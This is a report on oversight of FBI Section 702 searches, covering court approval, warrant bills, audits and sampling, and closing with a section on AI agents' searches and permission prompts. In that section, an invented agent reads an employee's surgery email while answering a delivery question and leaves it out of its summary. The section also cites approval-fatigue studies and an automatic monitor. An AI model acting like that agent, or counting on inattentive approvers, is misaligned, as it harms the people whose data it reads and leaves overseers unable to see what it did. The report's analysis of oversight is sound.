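Each of these decisions is defensible on its own. But a remedy can take more than a year to install and audit, and the court rules about once a year, so it repeatedly had to judge remedies with no track record. A court that treats every new remedy as a reason to wait may never refuse approval. The sharp fall in violations after 2021 suggests that waiting eventually worked, though tens of thousands of improper searches took place in the meantime. Refusal is also imprecise, because it threatens the surveillance of every foreign target, including those nobody disputes. Even if the court refused,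 the law allowed collection to continue while the government appealed.

The court can also approve rules that an agency's software does not fully enforce. The CIA's procedures required staff to justify each U.S. person query, but for at least three years its main FISA database let them run certain free-text searches without prompting them for a justification. The court kept approving the procedures during that time. The CIA disclosed the problem in 2024, after finding more than 10,000 searches that might have used an American's name or other identifier, according to Goitein. The court thought the true number was substantially lower.

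The judges usually hear only the government's side. They can appoint outside advisers, but Goitein objects that the 2024 law limited the issues they may address and made former officials more likely to be chosen. Goitein and James, in *Myths and Facts About Section 702 Backdoor Searches*, point to the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which the FISC approved many times. After the collection became public, three ordinary federal courts reviewed it. Two found it unlawful and the third doubted its legality. An appeal court later reversed one of the rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

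### The court order that the FBI never sought

The 2018 law required the FBI to get an order from the FISC, based on probable cause, before it read messages that certain searches had returned. Four conditions had to apply:

1. The search term identified an American.
2. The search was not designed to find foreign intelligence.
3. The agent ran it for a criminal investigation that the FBI had formally opened.
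4. The investigation did not relate to national security.

The rule had an exception for threats to life or serious injury. By September 2021 the government had reported several violations of the rule to the court but had never applied for an order. By Goitein's count from official statistics, the FBI should have sought one at least 100 times over six years but never did.

The FBI's software explains part of this. Its results page displayed about 100 characters of text around each search term, so staff saw part of a message without asking to, and some then opened the whole message. The software also labeled searches "foreign intelligence" by default, which kept them outside the rule unless the user changed the label.

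The third condition was a flaw in the law itself. The FBI routinely ran these searches before it had enough evidence to open a formal investigation. An agent could therefore read an American's messages without a judge's approval when the evidence was weakest, and needed a court order only after finding more evidence.

Congress replaced the rule in 2024 with a ban on searches made solely for evidence of a crime. Goitein estimates that the ban would have kept the FBI from reading Section 702 data in only four cases in 2023, out of more than 57,000 searches for Americans. Requiring a warrant for every U.S. person query would remove the dependence on the agent's stated purpose and the stage of the investigation, but the rule would still depend on the agent correctly labelling the person as an American.

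### What a judge can check

FISA has always required a judge's order for surveillance of a particular person inside the United States. A federal agent swears to a set of facts, the Justice Department submits the application, and a FISC judge decides, without hearing from anyone representing the target, whether the facts show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on the FBI's four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. A different judge had approved each one. The report identified 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, including agents' failure to disclose facts that weakened the FBI's case.

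The inspector general then checked whether other applications had similar problems. The Woods Procedures require an agent to keep a file with a document to support every factual statement in an application. Auditors chose 29 applications concerning Americans, made between 2014 and 2019. In a March 2020 memorandum, they reported that the FBI could not find the files for four of them. The other 25 all contained statements that the files contradicted or did not properly support, about 20 per application on average. In the full audit, published in September 2021, they counted more than 400 breaches of the Woods Procedures in the 29 applications. They also found that files were missing or incomplete for at least 179 of the more than 7,000 applications that the court had approved between January 2015 and March 2020.

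Most of the errors were small, such as a wrong date or a missing document. Judges had approved all 29 applications. The Justice Department and the FBI acknowledged 209 errors in them and considered four material, meaning that they could have affected the finding of probable cause. The four material errors involved at most four applications, or about one in seven. That is a much better record than "an average of 20 problems each" suggests, but it is still worrying for a process that relies on sworn facts.

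A judge can decide whether the stated facts justify a search, but has little means of checking whether they are true. This matters less for Section 702 searches than it might seem, because the FBI's typical failure was to search for an inadequate reason. Agents who searched for homicide victims or arrested protesters mostly told the truth about why, and a judge could have refused a search for a murder victim on the stated reason alone. A warrant rule would probably have stopped most of those searches, but it offers much less protection against an agent who gets the facts wrong.

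### The Hasbajrami ruling

Federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and was serving a 15-year sentence when the government revealed that some of its evidence derived from Section 702. The court let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again, keeping the right to appeal.

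In 2019 the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, held that the government had not needed a warrant to collect Agron Hasbajrami's emails with foreign targets. But the judges thought each search of the stored emails for him should count as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and had to be reasonable in itself. They sent the case back to the trial court in Brooklyn to find out what searches the FBI had run.

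The trial judge ruled in December 2024 that the searches had presumptively required a warrant. The decision became public in January 2025, and the published version dates from February, which is why accounts of the case give different dates. The judge reasoned that otherwise the government could build up a store of Americans' messages and search it whenever it liked. The Congressional Research Service explains that the judge accepted a "foreign intelligence exception", which allows a search without a warrant if two conditions hold:

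- The search serves a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement.
- Getting a warrant would hinder the government's work.

The searches for Hasbajrami met the first condition but not the second. Agents ran them over many months, and the government could not explain how applying for a warrant would have interfered.

The ruling did not help Hasbajrami, because the judge found that agents in 2011 had followed court-approved procedures in good faith and let the evidence stand. His second appeal was pending in March 2026, and the Second Circuit had apparently not decided it by early December. The FISC disagrees with the Brooklyn ruling and held again in 2024 that these searches need no warrant. If the Second Circuit upholds the ruling, an FBI agent could run a search that the FISC permits and then be unable to use the results in a New York courtroom.

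Croner (2026), in *A Response to the Brennan Center's "Myths and Facts"*, a defence of the current system, calls the Brooklyn ruling an outlier after nearly two decades of contrary FISC decisions. Goitein and James reply that all four judges on ordinary appeals courts who have addressed whether a search needs its own justification rejected the FISC's reasoning. One of the four was dissenting, and none decided that the justification must be a warrant. Four trial judges have sided with the FISC, though Goitein and James say most of them relied on a misleading Justice Department account of how agencies handle Americans' messages. The argument that a search is a separate event therefore looks fairly strong, but the argument that it requires a warrant rests mainly on one trial court's ruling.

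### The bills in Congress

In April 2024 the House voted 212 to 212 on an amendment that would have required officials to get a warrant or an individual FISA order before reading the contents of an American's messages. The tie defeated the amendment, which would have made exceptions for the person's consent, emergencies and some cybersecurity searches.

Bills introduced in 2026 revive the idea. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published an argument against two of them, the SAFE Act and the GSRA. Under both, an agent could run the search but would need a judge's order to open the messages it returned. A third proposal, from Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, would require judicial approval only for the FBI's searches, with an exception. The Brennan Center (2026) objects that the government would decide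 when the exception applied and that the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center would need no approval. It adds that the plan would give the courts more work than a warrant rule would.

The dispute over warrants also helped to end the statute. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that on 11 June 2026 the House rejected a short extension, which needed a two-thirds majority, by 218 votes to 198. Nineteen Republicans voted against it, and one of them, Thomas Massie, said the bill needed a warrant requirement to win Republican votes. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that in November more than 25 civil society groups again asked Congress to require a warrant or other court order. Wyden told Sledge that month that he had never felt so close to real reform.

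### What a warrant would change

Suppose one of these bills applied to the hypothetical Ohio engineer. The engineer's known emails with a foreign intelligence officer meet the query standard, but they are probably not enough for an individual FISA order, because exchanging emails with a spy does not make someone a foreign agent. The FBI could search for the engineer's address and learn that the store held some messages, but could not read them.

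The FBI could still read the officer's mail, including everything the engineer wrote to him. Goitein accepts this and compares it to the rule that police may use evidence they come across in plain view. The FBI would lose the engineer's correspondence with all the other targets, about which it has no specific information. The bill would stop the FBI from putting together everything the store holds on one American. How well it worked would depend on the definition of a search. If an agent could open the officer's mail and click on the engineer's name without running a query, as the FBI's participants filter once allowed, the warrant rule would be easy to avoid in cases like this one.

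Supporters of the current system argue that a warrant would come too late in an investigation. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says that agencies often search for information about an American as the first step in assessing a threat, before they could show probable cause. Klein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the 2024 reforms were working and that Congress should not require a court order for the FBI's searches. A recent Lawfare commentary also argues that the reforms are working.

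The compliance record doesn't settle whether a judge should approve searches. Agents lacked enough facts for only 18 of the 9,089 searches for Americans in the year after the 2024 law, so a judge who applied the same standard would have refused few of them. The argument for a warrant is that it requires probable cause, which is a higher standard, and takes the decision away from the agency. People who think the query standard protects Americans well enough can cite the low number of violations, but people who think the government should need probable cause to read an American's private messages will object to most of the other 9,071 searches as well.

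In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the classified record and found that the government had offered "little justification" for the value of the FBI's searches, which numbered nearly five million between 2019 and 2022. Goitein adds that in the few successful cases the government cited, it could apparently have obtained a warrant or the person's consent, or relied on the emergency exception, and that the Board's chair agreed. This counts strongly against the government, which had every reason to produce its best examples. It is weaker evidence about the much smaller number of searches the FBI runs now, which agents presumably choose with more care.

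Goitein also thinks a warrant requirement could end the "audit fatigue" that some FBI staff describe. If a judge made the decision, an agent with a weak request would face a refusal instead of a disciplinary case. That seems right for errors of judgment, but agents would still mistype search terms and leave out limiters after a judge had approved the search.

### Whether the courts could cope

The FBI reported 7,413 searches in 2025. It once ran 200,000 a year, which gave some force to opponents' past argument that a warrant rule would overwhelm the courts. The leading bills would require an order only for searches that return messages, so the number of applications would depend on how often that happens.

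Croner notes that 28 percent of the 2025 searches returned something and estimates more than 2,000 applications a year. Goitein uses an older government figure, under which checking first whether the American had been in contact with a target would remove 98 percent of the applications. She applied it to the 2024 total and got about 110. Both rates can be applied to the same counts:

| Searches for Americans | If 2 percent need an order | If 28 percent need an order |
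|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025: 7,413 | 148 | 2,076 |
| All four agencies, 2024: 13,363 | 267 | 3,742 |

Croner's rate is the better guide to how often searches now succeed, because Goitein's comes from years when agents searched far more loosely. But his rate also counts searches that returned only data about messages, for which the leading bills would not always require a warrant. Many agents who got a result would also have too little evidence to apply for a warrant, which Goitein and James regard as a benefit of the reform. They also warn that 7,413 may be too low, since the FBI used its unlogged filter for an unknown part of the reporting year. The number of FBI applications would probably fall between the two estimates.

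Even 2,076 new applications a year looks manageable for the judges. The FISC approved more than 7,000 ordinary FISA applications between January 2015 and March 2020, or about 1,300 a year. The new applications would add about one and a half times that load, or fewer than four a week for each of the court's 11 judges. The judges also have their regular courts to run, so Congress might need to add more of them, but that is an ordinary administrative problem.

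Preparing the applications would take more work than reading them. An individual FISA application needs a sworn statement of facts, a description of the information sought and the Attorney General's approval. If each took 30 hours of agents' and lawyers' time, which is only a guess, 2,076 applications would occupy about 35 people full time. The FBI could staff that, but the delay in each case is a more serious problem, and the emergency exception would cover only the most urgent cases.

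But no court could rule individually on every term in a large batch, such as the 1.9 million search terms that the FBI ran in 2021 to find victims of foreign hackers. This is presumably why the 2024 amendment exempted some cybersecurity searches. Any new bill would need a similar exemption, or the FBI would have to give up searches on that scale.

### Approval in Europe

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided in May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights found three main faults in the bulk interception that Britain had carried out under a 2000 law. A government minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception. The warrant applications had not described the categories of search terms that analysts would use. Analysts had not needed prior internal approval to use terms linked to an identifiable person.

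The court accepted that nobody could list every search term in advance, because there were too many and they changed too often. It required an independent body to approve at least the types or categories of terms. That body need not be a court, but it must be independent of the government. Before using a term tied to an identifiable person, the agency must record why the term is necessary and proportionate, and someone else in the agency must check the reason.

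The FBI's present rules already do something like the second part, since a lawyer must approve each search for an American, but the European rule protects identifiable people of any nationality. The first part would be new to the FISC, which approves a general standard for searching, not categories of terms. Approving categories might have caught the search for 19,000 campaign donors, because a judge who saw "donors to a congressional campaign" on the list would surely have asked questions. But if the approved category had been "people linked to foreign influence operations", the analyst could have put the donors into it by the same mistaken reasoning, without the judge knowing.

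Britain has since gone further than the court required. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister still issues warrants for bulk interception, but a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve them. British agencies also need a separate warrant, also approved by a commissioner, to select the content of messages from someone known to be in the British Islands. American reformers want something similar, but the British rule depends on a person's location rather than citizenship. An American bill would protect a U.S. citizen living in Paris but not a French tourist in New York.

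The British system failed in a similar way. MI5, the domestic security service, kept intercepted material in a computer system where it could not reliably control who copied the data or when staff deleted it. In its warrant applications, MI5 had assured ministers and, from 2018, the commissioners that it had the controls the law required. It reported the problem to the commissioners' office in February 2019, although people inside the service had known of serious risks for years. Sir Adrian Fulford, the judge who led the office, concluded that MI5's handling of the data was "undoubtedly unlawful". His office then required MI5 to show more evidence of its safeguards before the commissioners would approve new warrants. In January 2023 a tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence services found that the failings went back to late 2014. It also faulted the Home Secretary for approving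 warrants without making adequate enquiries, but it did not cancel the warrants.

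## Audits after the search

A lawyer or judge who approves a search knows only what the agent plans to do, but a later audit can catch mistakes in how the agent did it, such as mistyping the approved phone number or leaving off the limiter. The FBI's violations became public largely because NSD's lawyers reviewed past searches and reported the improper ones to the FISC. Agents reported few violations themselves. In the year after the 2024 law, NSD found 127 violations among the searches labelled as U.S. person queries, and field offices reported four more on their own, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. However, NSD was by then reviewing the logs every week, which left agents little time to report violations first.

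### How NSD chooses what to read

Before 2024, NSD audited searches mainly by visiting FBI field offices. Each year its lawyers picked some offices and generally reviewed searches from a 90-day period in each. They checked whether each search met the query standard and whether staff had labelled Americans correctly. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that large offices with many FISA investigations came first, so NSD reached some small ones only once every four years. The pandemic reduced these visits while the FBI was running many of its worst batches of searches. The FISC warned in 2023 that serious violations might have gone undetected because NSD could review only a fraction of the searches.

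The 2024 law gave the Justice Department 180 days to audit each search that the FBI labelled as a U.S. person query, but the department's National Security Division (NSD) starts auditing each week's logs the following week. FBI auditors review the same searches and try to finish within a week. Among other things, they check that the term in the log matches the one on the approval form, that the agent applied the approved limiters, and that the approver had the authority to approve. If something looks wrong, they email the agent, copy a lawyer and record the answer in a worksheet. NSD consults the worksheet before contacting the agent, so that the agent doesn't have to answer the same question twice.

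NSD also scheduled quarterly reviews of all batch jobs, all sensitive searches and all searches made solely for evidence of a crime. It still reviews only a sample of the searches that staff labelled as foreign. Agents do not have to record a reason for these searches, so NSD lawyers send questionnaires and interview agents about searches they may have run months earlier and no longer remember. NSD planned to review the Washington, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles offices every other year and the rest every three or four years. It has since told the inspector general that staffing and other work may change the plan.

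Weekly reading also lets lawyers correct mistakes sooner. If an analyst misunderstood a rule at an office that lawyers reviewed every four years, the next review was two years away on average. Now a lawyer can correct the analyst within weeks, provided the searches are labeled correctly.

### What the samples found

Two audits by the FBI and two by NSD give most of the public evidence from samples:

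| Auditor and period | Searches reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,159, including 1,385 for Americans or presumed Americans | 82 percent met the query standard |
| FBI, July 2021 to March 2022 | 558, including 446 for Americans or presumed Americans | 96 percent met the query standard |
| NSD, May and June 2024 | 498 labelled as foreign, picked at random from 45 field offices and 7 headquarters units | 4 broke a rule (0.8 percent) |
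| NSD, periods of 60 to 90 days between April 2024 and January 2025 | 10,667 labelled as foreign, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 149 broke a rule (1.4 percent), 64 of them mislabelled searches for Americans |

If the FBI picked its samples at random, each figure could be off by about 1.6 points either way, so the rise from 82 to 96 percent is too large to be luck. But some of the rise may reflect changes in the auditors rather than the agents. NSD staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the FBI's auditors understood the query standard better by the second audit, so some of their earlier verdicts may have been wrong, in either direction. NSD itself found a failure rate of 9.4 percent for 2021, about half the 18 percent that the FBI's auditors found in the year to March 2021. The two figures cover different months and different searches, so both could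 be right, but the gap is a reason not to treat any single compliance rate from those years as exact.

Of the four violations in NSD's random sample, two were searches for Americans that agents had labelled as foreign. One was a typing error, and one was a type of spam search that the rules now allow.

The office reviews are about 21 times the size of the random sample but not 21 times as informative, because violations cluster. One employee's 43 spam searches and the 37 that someone mislabelled because of outdated guidance account for more than half of the 149 violations. If NSD had skipped the spam searcher's office, the total would have fallen by more than a quarter. It's more realistic to treat these reviews as a sample of 19 offices than as 10,667 separate decisions.

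### What a random sample can catch

Another random sample of 498 searches would probably not have contained exactly four violations, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 0.8 percent. One way to find the plausible range is to ask how surprising the result would be under different true rates, assuming that every search had an equal chance of selection:

- If 0.2 percent of all foreign-labelled searches broke a rule, a sample of 498 would contain one violation on average. About 2 percent of samples would contain four or more.
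- If 2.1 percent did, a sample would contain about ten on average. About 2 percent of samples would contain four or fewer.

The 95 percent confidence range is 0.2 to 2.1 percent, because any rate outside it would make the actual result more surprising than a rate at either limit would.

The same method applied to the two hidden searches for Americans gives a range of about 0.05 to 1.4 percent. In the earlier example of a million foreign-labelled searches, that would mean 500 to 14,000 such searches. The FBI's yearly statistics cover only searches for Americans, so they do not show the real number of foreign-labelled searches. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board asked how the 2021 change in the default setting had affected searches for foreigners, the FBI could not reconstruct the figures, blaming "the shutdown of a critical system and loss of personnel".

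Auditors can also use a sample to detect a particular abuse. The FBI reported 2,964,643 search terms for Americans in 2021. Suppose auditors had picked 500 of them at random, and one bad batch contained 19,000 terms, the size of the search for campaign donors.

1. The batch makes up 19,000 ÷ 2,964,643, or 0.64 percent, of the total.
2. Each pick therefore has a 99.36 percent chance of missing it.
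3. The chance that all 500 picks miss it is 0.9936 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 4 percent.

The auditors would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one search from the batch, and on average they would find three. If there were only 19 bad searches in the whole year, the same sample would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those 19, the auditors would have to read about 430,000 searches.

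Random sampling is therefore good at finding a widespread problem or a huge batch, but nearly useless for catching an agent who looks up a former partner once. This is the best argument for reviewing every search. In the first year of full reviews, seven of the 9,089 labelled searches were for members of the media without the Deputy Director's approval. A random sample of 1,000 would have estimated the overall violation rate fairly well, probably at between 0.8 and 2.3 percent, but would have had only a 56 percent chance of including any of the seven.

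### Why office visits miss batches

An agent runs a batch of searches on one day, in one office. Suppose NSD visits that office every four years and reads every search from a 90-day period. That period covers 90 of 1,461 days, so the review has about a 6 percent chance of including the batch, whether the batch contains 100 terms or 100,000. The chance rises to about 8 percent if NSD visits every three years and 12 percent if it visits every other year.

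The 500 random picks would catch the 19,000-term batch 96 percent of the time, with far less reading, because they are spread over every office and every day. NSD's actual random sample covered only May and June 2024, so it would have missed a batch of foreign-labelled terms run in July. In 2025 NSD carried out two more FBI-wide reviews of about three months each, which together could cover up to half a year.

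Yet NSD did find tens of thousands of improper batch searches between 2019 and 2021. The most likely explanation is that there were many improper batches. If staff at offices on a four-year audit cycle ran ten of them at unrelated times, NSD would have about a 47 percent chance of catching at least one. The batches in the court opinions are therefore probably only some of those that broke the rules, although NSD may have learned of some of the batches in the opinions without an audit.

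Weak detection may also help explain why NSD's audits found no significant problems for several years after 2008 and then a rising number from about 2016. Agents may have become more careless or used batches more often, but finding no significant problems on short visits to a few offices was not strong evidence that the other offices were following the rules.

NSD now reviews every batch job that the logs record, so finding one no longer depends on chance. These reviews take little work because agents now run few batch jobs and all the terms in a batch usually share a justification.

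Visits still have advantages over a list of random searches. The lawyers question agents and their supervisors, train staff and give the office's leaders a written report. They also watch people use the software, which is how they noticed the participants filter.

### Searches that never reach the auditors

More auditors and bigger samples would not have found any searches made through the participants filter, because the logs didn't record those searches.

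A review of "all" queries covers only the logs that auditors receive. The FBI's auditors began reviewing all U.S. person queries in April 2024, but they did not receive logs from a second Section 702 system, which was used much less, until March 2025. NSD's weekly logs cover both systems.

Searches for Americans that are mislabelled as foreign do appear in the logs, but NSD only samples the searches labelled foreign. The full review therefore does not cover the searches for Americans that are most likely to lack a lawyer's approval. The 66 that NSD found in its two samples are the best evidence of how many there are.

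Auditors can also read a bad search and pass it. Two teams can estimate how often this happens by reading the same searches. Suppose that NSD flags 100 violations and the FBI's auditors flag 80, with 64 on both lists. The FBI's auditors have caught 64 percent of the violations NSD found. If they catch 64 percent of all violations, the true total is 80 ÷ 0.64, or 125. The two teams found 116 between them, so both missed about nine. The real number missed would probably be higher, since a violation that is hard for one team to see is likely to be hard for the other.

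Nobody has published such an estimate. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General decided that comparing the two teams' results was impractical, partly because each team's findings can influence the other's and partly because the FBI's auditors keep theirs in a constantly changing spreadsheet. NSD says it reaches its own decisions, but the method requires both teams to make their lists without sharing any findings. To try it, the teams would only need to review the same few hundred searches a year separately before comparing notes.

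### Who does the auditing

NSD is arguably the most independent of the regular auditors. It is separate from the FBI and has reported the FBI's failures to the FISC for years. It also reviews every U.S. person query at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center and every U.S. person search term that the NSA approves, so it can compare the agencies. NSD has some reason to present the record favourably because it also argues for the programme before the court, but it told the court even about its disagreements with the FBI.

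NSD's lack of access to the FBI's systems seems a more serious weakness, since its lawyers cannot try out a button to see what it does. FBI and NSD staff both suggested a practice version of the main database, where people could learn to search without touching real messages and look for features that might break the rules. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that the database is too old to support one.

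The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing is closer to the software but has less standing. When Attorney General William Barr authorised it, he specified that an Assistant Director should lead it. Since the 2025 reorganisation, an acting section chief has run it and reported to the head of the Inspection Division. The Justice Department had not approved the change by October 2025. A section chief presumably finds it harder than an Assistant Director would to challenge senior managers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board says the office's work and its staff of seven auditors have not changed.

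The inspector general counted three employees and three contractors in the unit that audits these searches, with more than a dozen posts vacant. The unit had found candidates, but a government hiring freeze in January 2025 stopped them from joining. The contract that supplies half the team was due to end in 2026. The unit has no lawyers of its own, and NSD witnesses thought it lacked the expertise to decide alone what the government must report to the court.

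Six auditors can read every search only because agents now search so little. The 9,089 searches in the first full year come to about 175 a week, or 29 per auditor. In 2022, the FBI ran 204,090 searches for Americans, which would have given each auditor about 650 a week. If the number of searches rises even partway back, as some officials hope, full review could become superficial without anyone deciding to weaken it.

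The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is further from the daily work and should be freer to criticise. But its April 2026 report names only one member, Beth Williams, and without a quorum the Board could not vote on the findings. It had a quorum when it approved the project in December 2024. A vote would have recorded each member's agreement or dissent, which matters because the report calls the programme one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools just before a renewal debate.

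### After the full-audit requirement ended

The legal duty to audit every U.S. person query ended on 20 April 2026. Less than three weeks earlier, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had reported that NSD and the FBI's auditors were both still reading all of these queries every week.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had recommended that NSD continue its reviews regardless of what happened to the law, and that the FBI's auditors stop duplicating those reviews and instead use samples or look at what NSD leaves out. In its September 2025 reply, the FBI promised to keep working with NSD to review all U.S. person queries. The FBI's 2024 search procedures set no end date for NSD's reviews, but the current procedures are still secret. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly since April whether the full reviews continue.

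The official reports will be slow to settle the question. The government publishes a compliance assessment for each six-month period, and the one for June to November 2024 came out in February 2026. At that pace, the assessment covering April 2026 would appear in the summer of 2027, after the current court order expires.

NSD may well have kept doing the reviews. It must still report violations to the court, and its staff told the inspector general that they could not rely on the FBI's auditors to find those violations. Reading 175 searches a week is also not a huge job for a Justice Department division. But NSD moved auditors from other work to meet the 2024 requirement, and it could now move them back without breaking the statute.

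### Software that checks searches

The FBI's auditors have built software to make up for their small numbers. Soon after the 2024 law passed, they introduced dashboards that let FBI lawyers and senior managers see staff searches and produce reports on them, but only after the searches have happened.

The Query Assistant, which the FBI planned to launch in August 2025, checks a proposed search before an agent runs it. The agent enters the term, label, purpose and justification. The tool rates the search as low, medium or high risk, explains why it may or may not meet the query standard, and links to the rules. It recognises some terms that probably belong to Americans, such as U.S. phone numbers, passport numbers and Social Security numbers, and prompts the agent to confirm a label that doesn't fit. It can also compare the proposed search with descriptions of past violations that the government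 has reported to the court.

The tool had not launched when the DOJ Office of the Inspector General examined it, so there was no evidence of whether it works. Several witnesses thought making agents use it would discourage searching even more. One worried that agents would trust the score too much and drop a proper search that the tool had rated as high risk, when they could have fixed the justification or asked a lawyer. An agent could also reword a weak reason until the score improved, then run an improper search. A tool that learns from reported violations will be better at spotting mistakes that auditors already know how to find.

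The Query Assistant's biggest limitation is that, like the approval form, it is separate from the database. An agent could get the right search approved and then mistype the term or leave off the limiter when entering it in the database. The developers were working on detecting typing errors, but that will help only if the agent also makes the error in the tool.

The label check might be more useful to auditors than to agents. NSD samples foreign-labelled searches because it cannot read them all, but software could run the same check on every one and list the U.S. phone numbers and Social Security numbers. That would find a whole mislabelled batch at once. It would miss most email addresses, which don't show the owner's nationality, so the lawyers would still need to review samples.

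The developers were also exploring machine learning to help agents write their justifications. This could undermine one purpose of the requirement, which is to make agents think about the standard. If software supplies the wording, a good justification is weaker evidence that the agent thought about the standard, and auditors would have to check the underlying facts more often.

In 2024 Congress also ordered a study of software that could monitor the FBI's searches in close to real time. If an analyst misunderstood a rule, such software could stop them after a few searches, before they repeated the error for a week. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce such a system within a year. Until the FBI replaces its main database, people will have to do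 most of the checking from the logs.

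## How AI agents search data and what oversight they have now

The FBI's planned Query Assistant would check searches that people write, whereas an AI agent writes its own, often several for one request. The person who made the request may see only a summary of what the agent found. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that 24 of them came out or gained major new abilities to act on their own in 2024 or 2025.

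A user may give an agent access to data by connecting a chatbot to an email account, opening a folder to an agent that runs on a desktop computer, or letting an agent operate a web browser. The agent can then usually read whatever the user can read there. A company can also give an agent its own account. Some business agents, six of the 30 agents in the index, can start work without a request when an email arrives or a database changes.

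### One request and ten searches

Agents search in a loop. The language model writes a search, a search tool returns documents, and the model reads them and either answers or searches again. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, studied 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to a research search service between June and December 2025, and grouped them into 3.97 million sessions. Nearly half of the sessions had only one search, and about 90 percent of the others had between two and ten. Within a session, more than half of the searches came less than ten seconds after the previous one.

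The researchers also compared each search in a sample with the one before it. About 37 percent moved to a related topic, 32 percent nearly repeated the previous search, 22 percent narrowed it and 9 percent broadened it. The invented session below has the same mix. A manager asks an agent that can search the company's mail and files why a pump order for a customer, Marlow Water, shipped three weeks late.

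| | The agent's search | Change | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pump order Marlow Water shipped late reason | | The customer's complaint |
| 2 | Marlow Water pump order delay | Repeat | The same complaint |
| 3 | Marlow Water pump order 4471 delivery date | Narrower | A note that valves from Kestrel arrived late |
| 4 | Kestrel valves late delivery March | New topic | A purchase request sent to Ruth Pell |
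| 5 | Kestrel valves purchase approval Ruth Pell | Narrower | The request waited 16 days |
| 6 | Ruth Pell out of office March | New topic | An automatic reply, and an email to the personnel office about surgery |
| 7 | Ruth Pell absence March | Repeat | The same two emails |
| 8 | purchasing approvals cover for Ruth Pell | New topic | A colleague asking who is in charge |
| 9 | purchasing approvals cover | Broader | The company's policy on absences |
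| 10 | who covers purchasing approvals | Repeat | The same policy |

The agent tells the manager in two sentences that a purchase approval waited 16 days while the buyer was away and that nobody was covering for her. The answer is correct but leaves out the surgery, so the manager has no reason to suspect that the agent read about it.

The agent found Ruth Pell's name, which the manager had never typed, in the results of its fourth search and used it as a search term in the fifth. Agents seem to do this often. On average, 54 percent of the new words in a search had already appeared in documents returned earlier in the session, and 78 percent had when the agent was narrowing its search. This overlap does not prove that the agent took the words from those documents. The service also searches web pages, so agents may behave differently in private mail. But someone who approved the manager's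 request in advance could not have known whom the agent would search for.

### Searches with no fixed term

FBI queries look for a fixed term, but many agents use tools that search by meaning. The software turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It turns the search into numbers the same way and returns the documents whose lists are closest. In the service Ning and colleagues studied, which works this way, the agent asked for one, five or ten documents at a time in about 92 percent of sessions and rarely changed the number during a session. A search for ten documents returns ten even if none is relevant.

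A search by meaning can single out people without using a name or phone number. In a company's mail, a search for "staff who may be about to resign" would bring up particular employees' messages. If the log recorded only the query, an auditor could not tell whose mail the agent had read. The research service's logs did not store the returned documents either, but the researchers could recover them by running the searches again because the service's collection of web pages never changes. An auditor could not do that reliably with a mailbox, where people add and delete messages all day.

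One instruction can also set off thousands of searches. If the manager asks the agent to check 2,000 customer accounts for signs of late deliveries, it could divide the work among 20 other agents, called subagents. At ten searches per account, they would run 20,000 searches, slightly more than the FBI's batch for campaign donors. If each search took ten seconds and the subagents worked at the same time, they would finish in under three hours. The NSA's earlier alert list also involved automatic searches, but people had chosen the phone numbers on it.

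### How people respond to permission prompts

The most familiar safeguard is a prompt that asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of these prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because most prompts are probably for harmless actions. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent submits for approval.

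Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check by a second AI model blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

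Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing prompts with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. In another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed the agent's actions themselves stopped 60 percent of those that went beyond the task. Fatigue can't explain the whole gap between 60 percent and 13.6 percent, because Anthropic's testers did badly even at the start. The tasks and the kinds of action probably mattered too.

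The second experiment also let some participants write their own rules for the agent, which seems a good way to avoid constant prompts. In the first round, the share of overreaching actions this group stopped was about 25 percentage points lower than for people who reviewed actions themselves. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 16 people wrote rules. When their rules referred an overreaching action to them for a decision, they approved it 67 percent of the time.

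Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so some of them are still watching it work.

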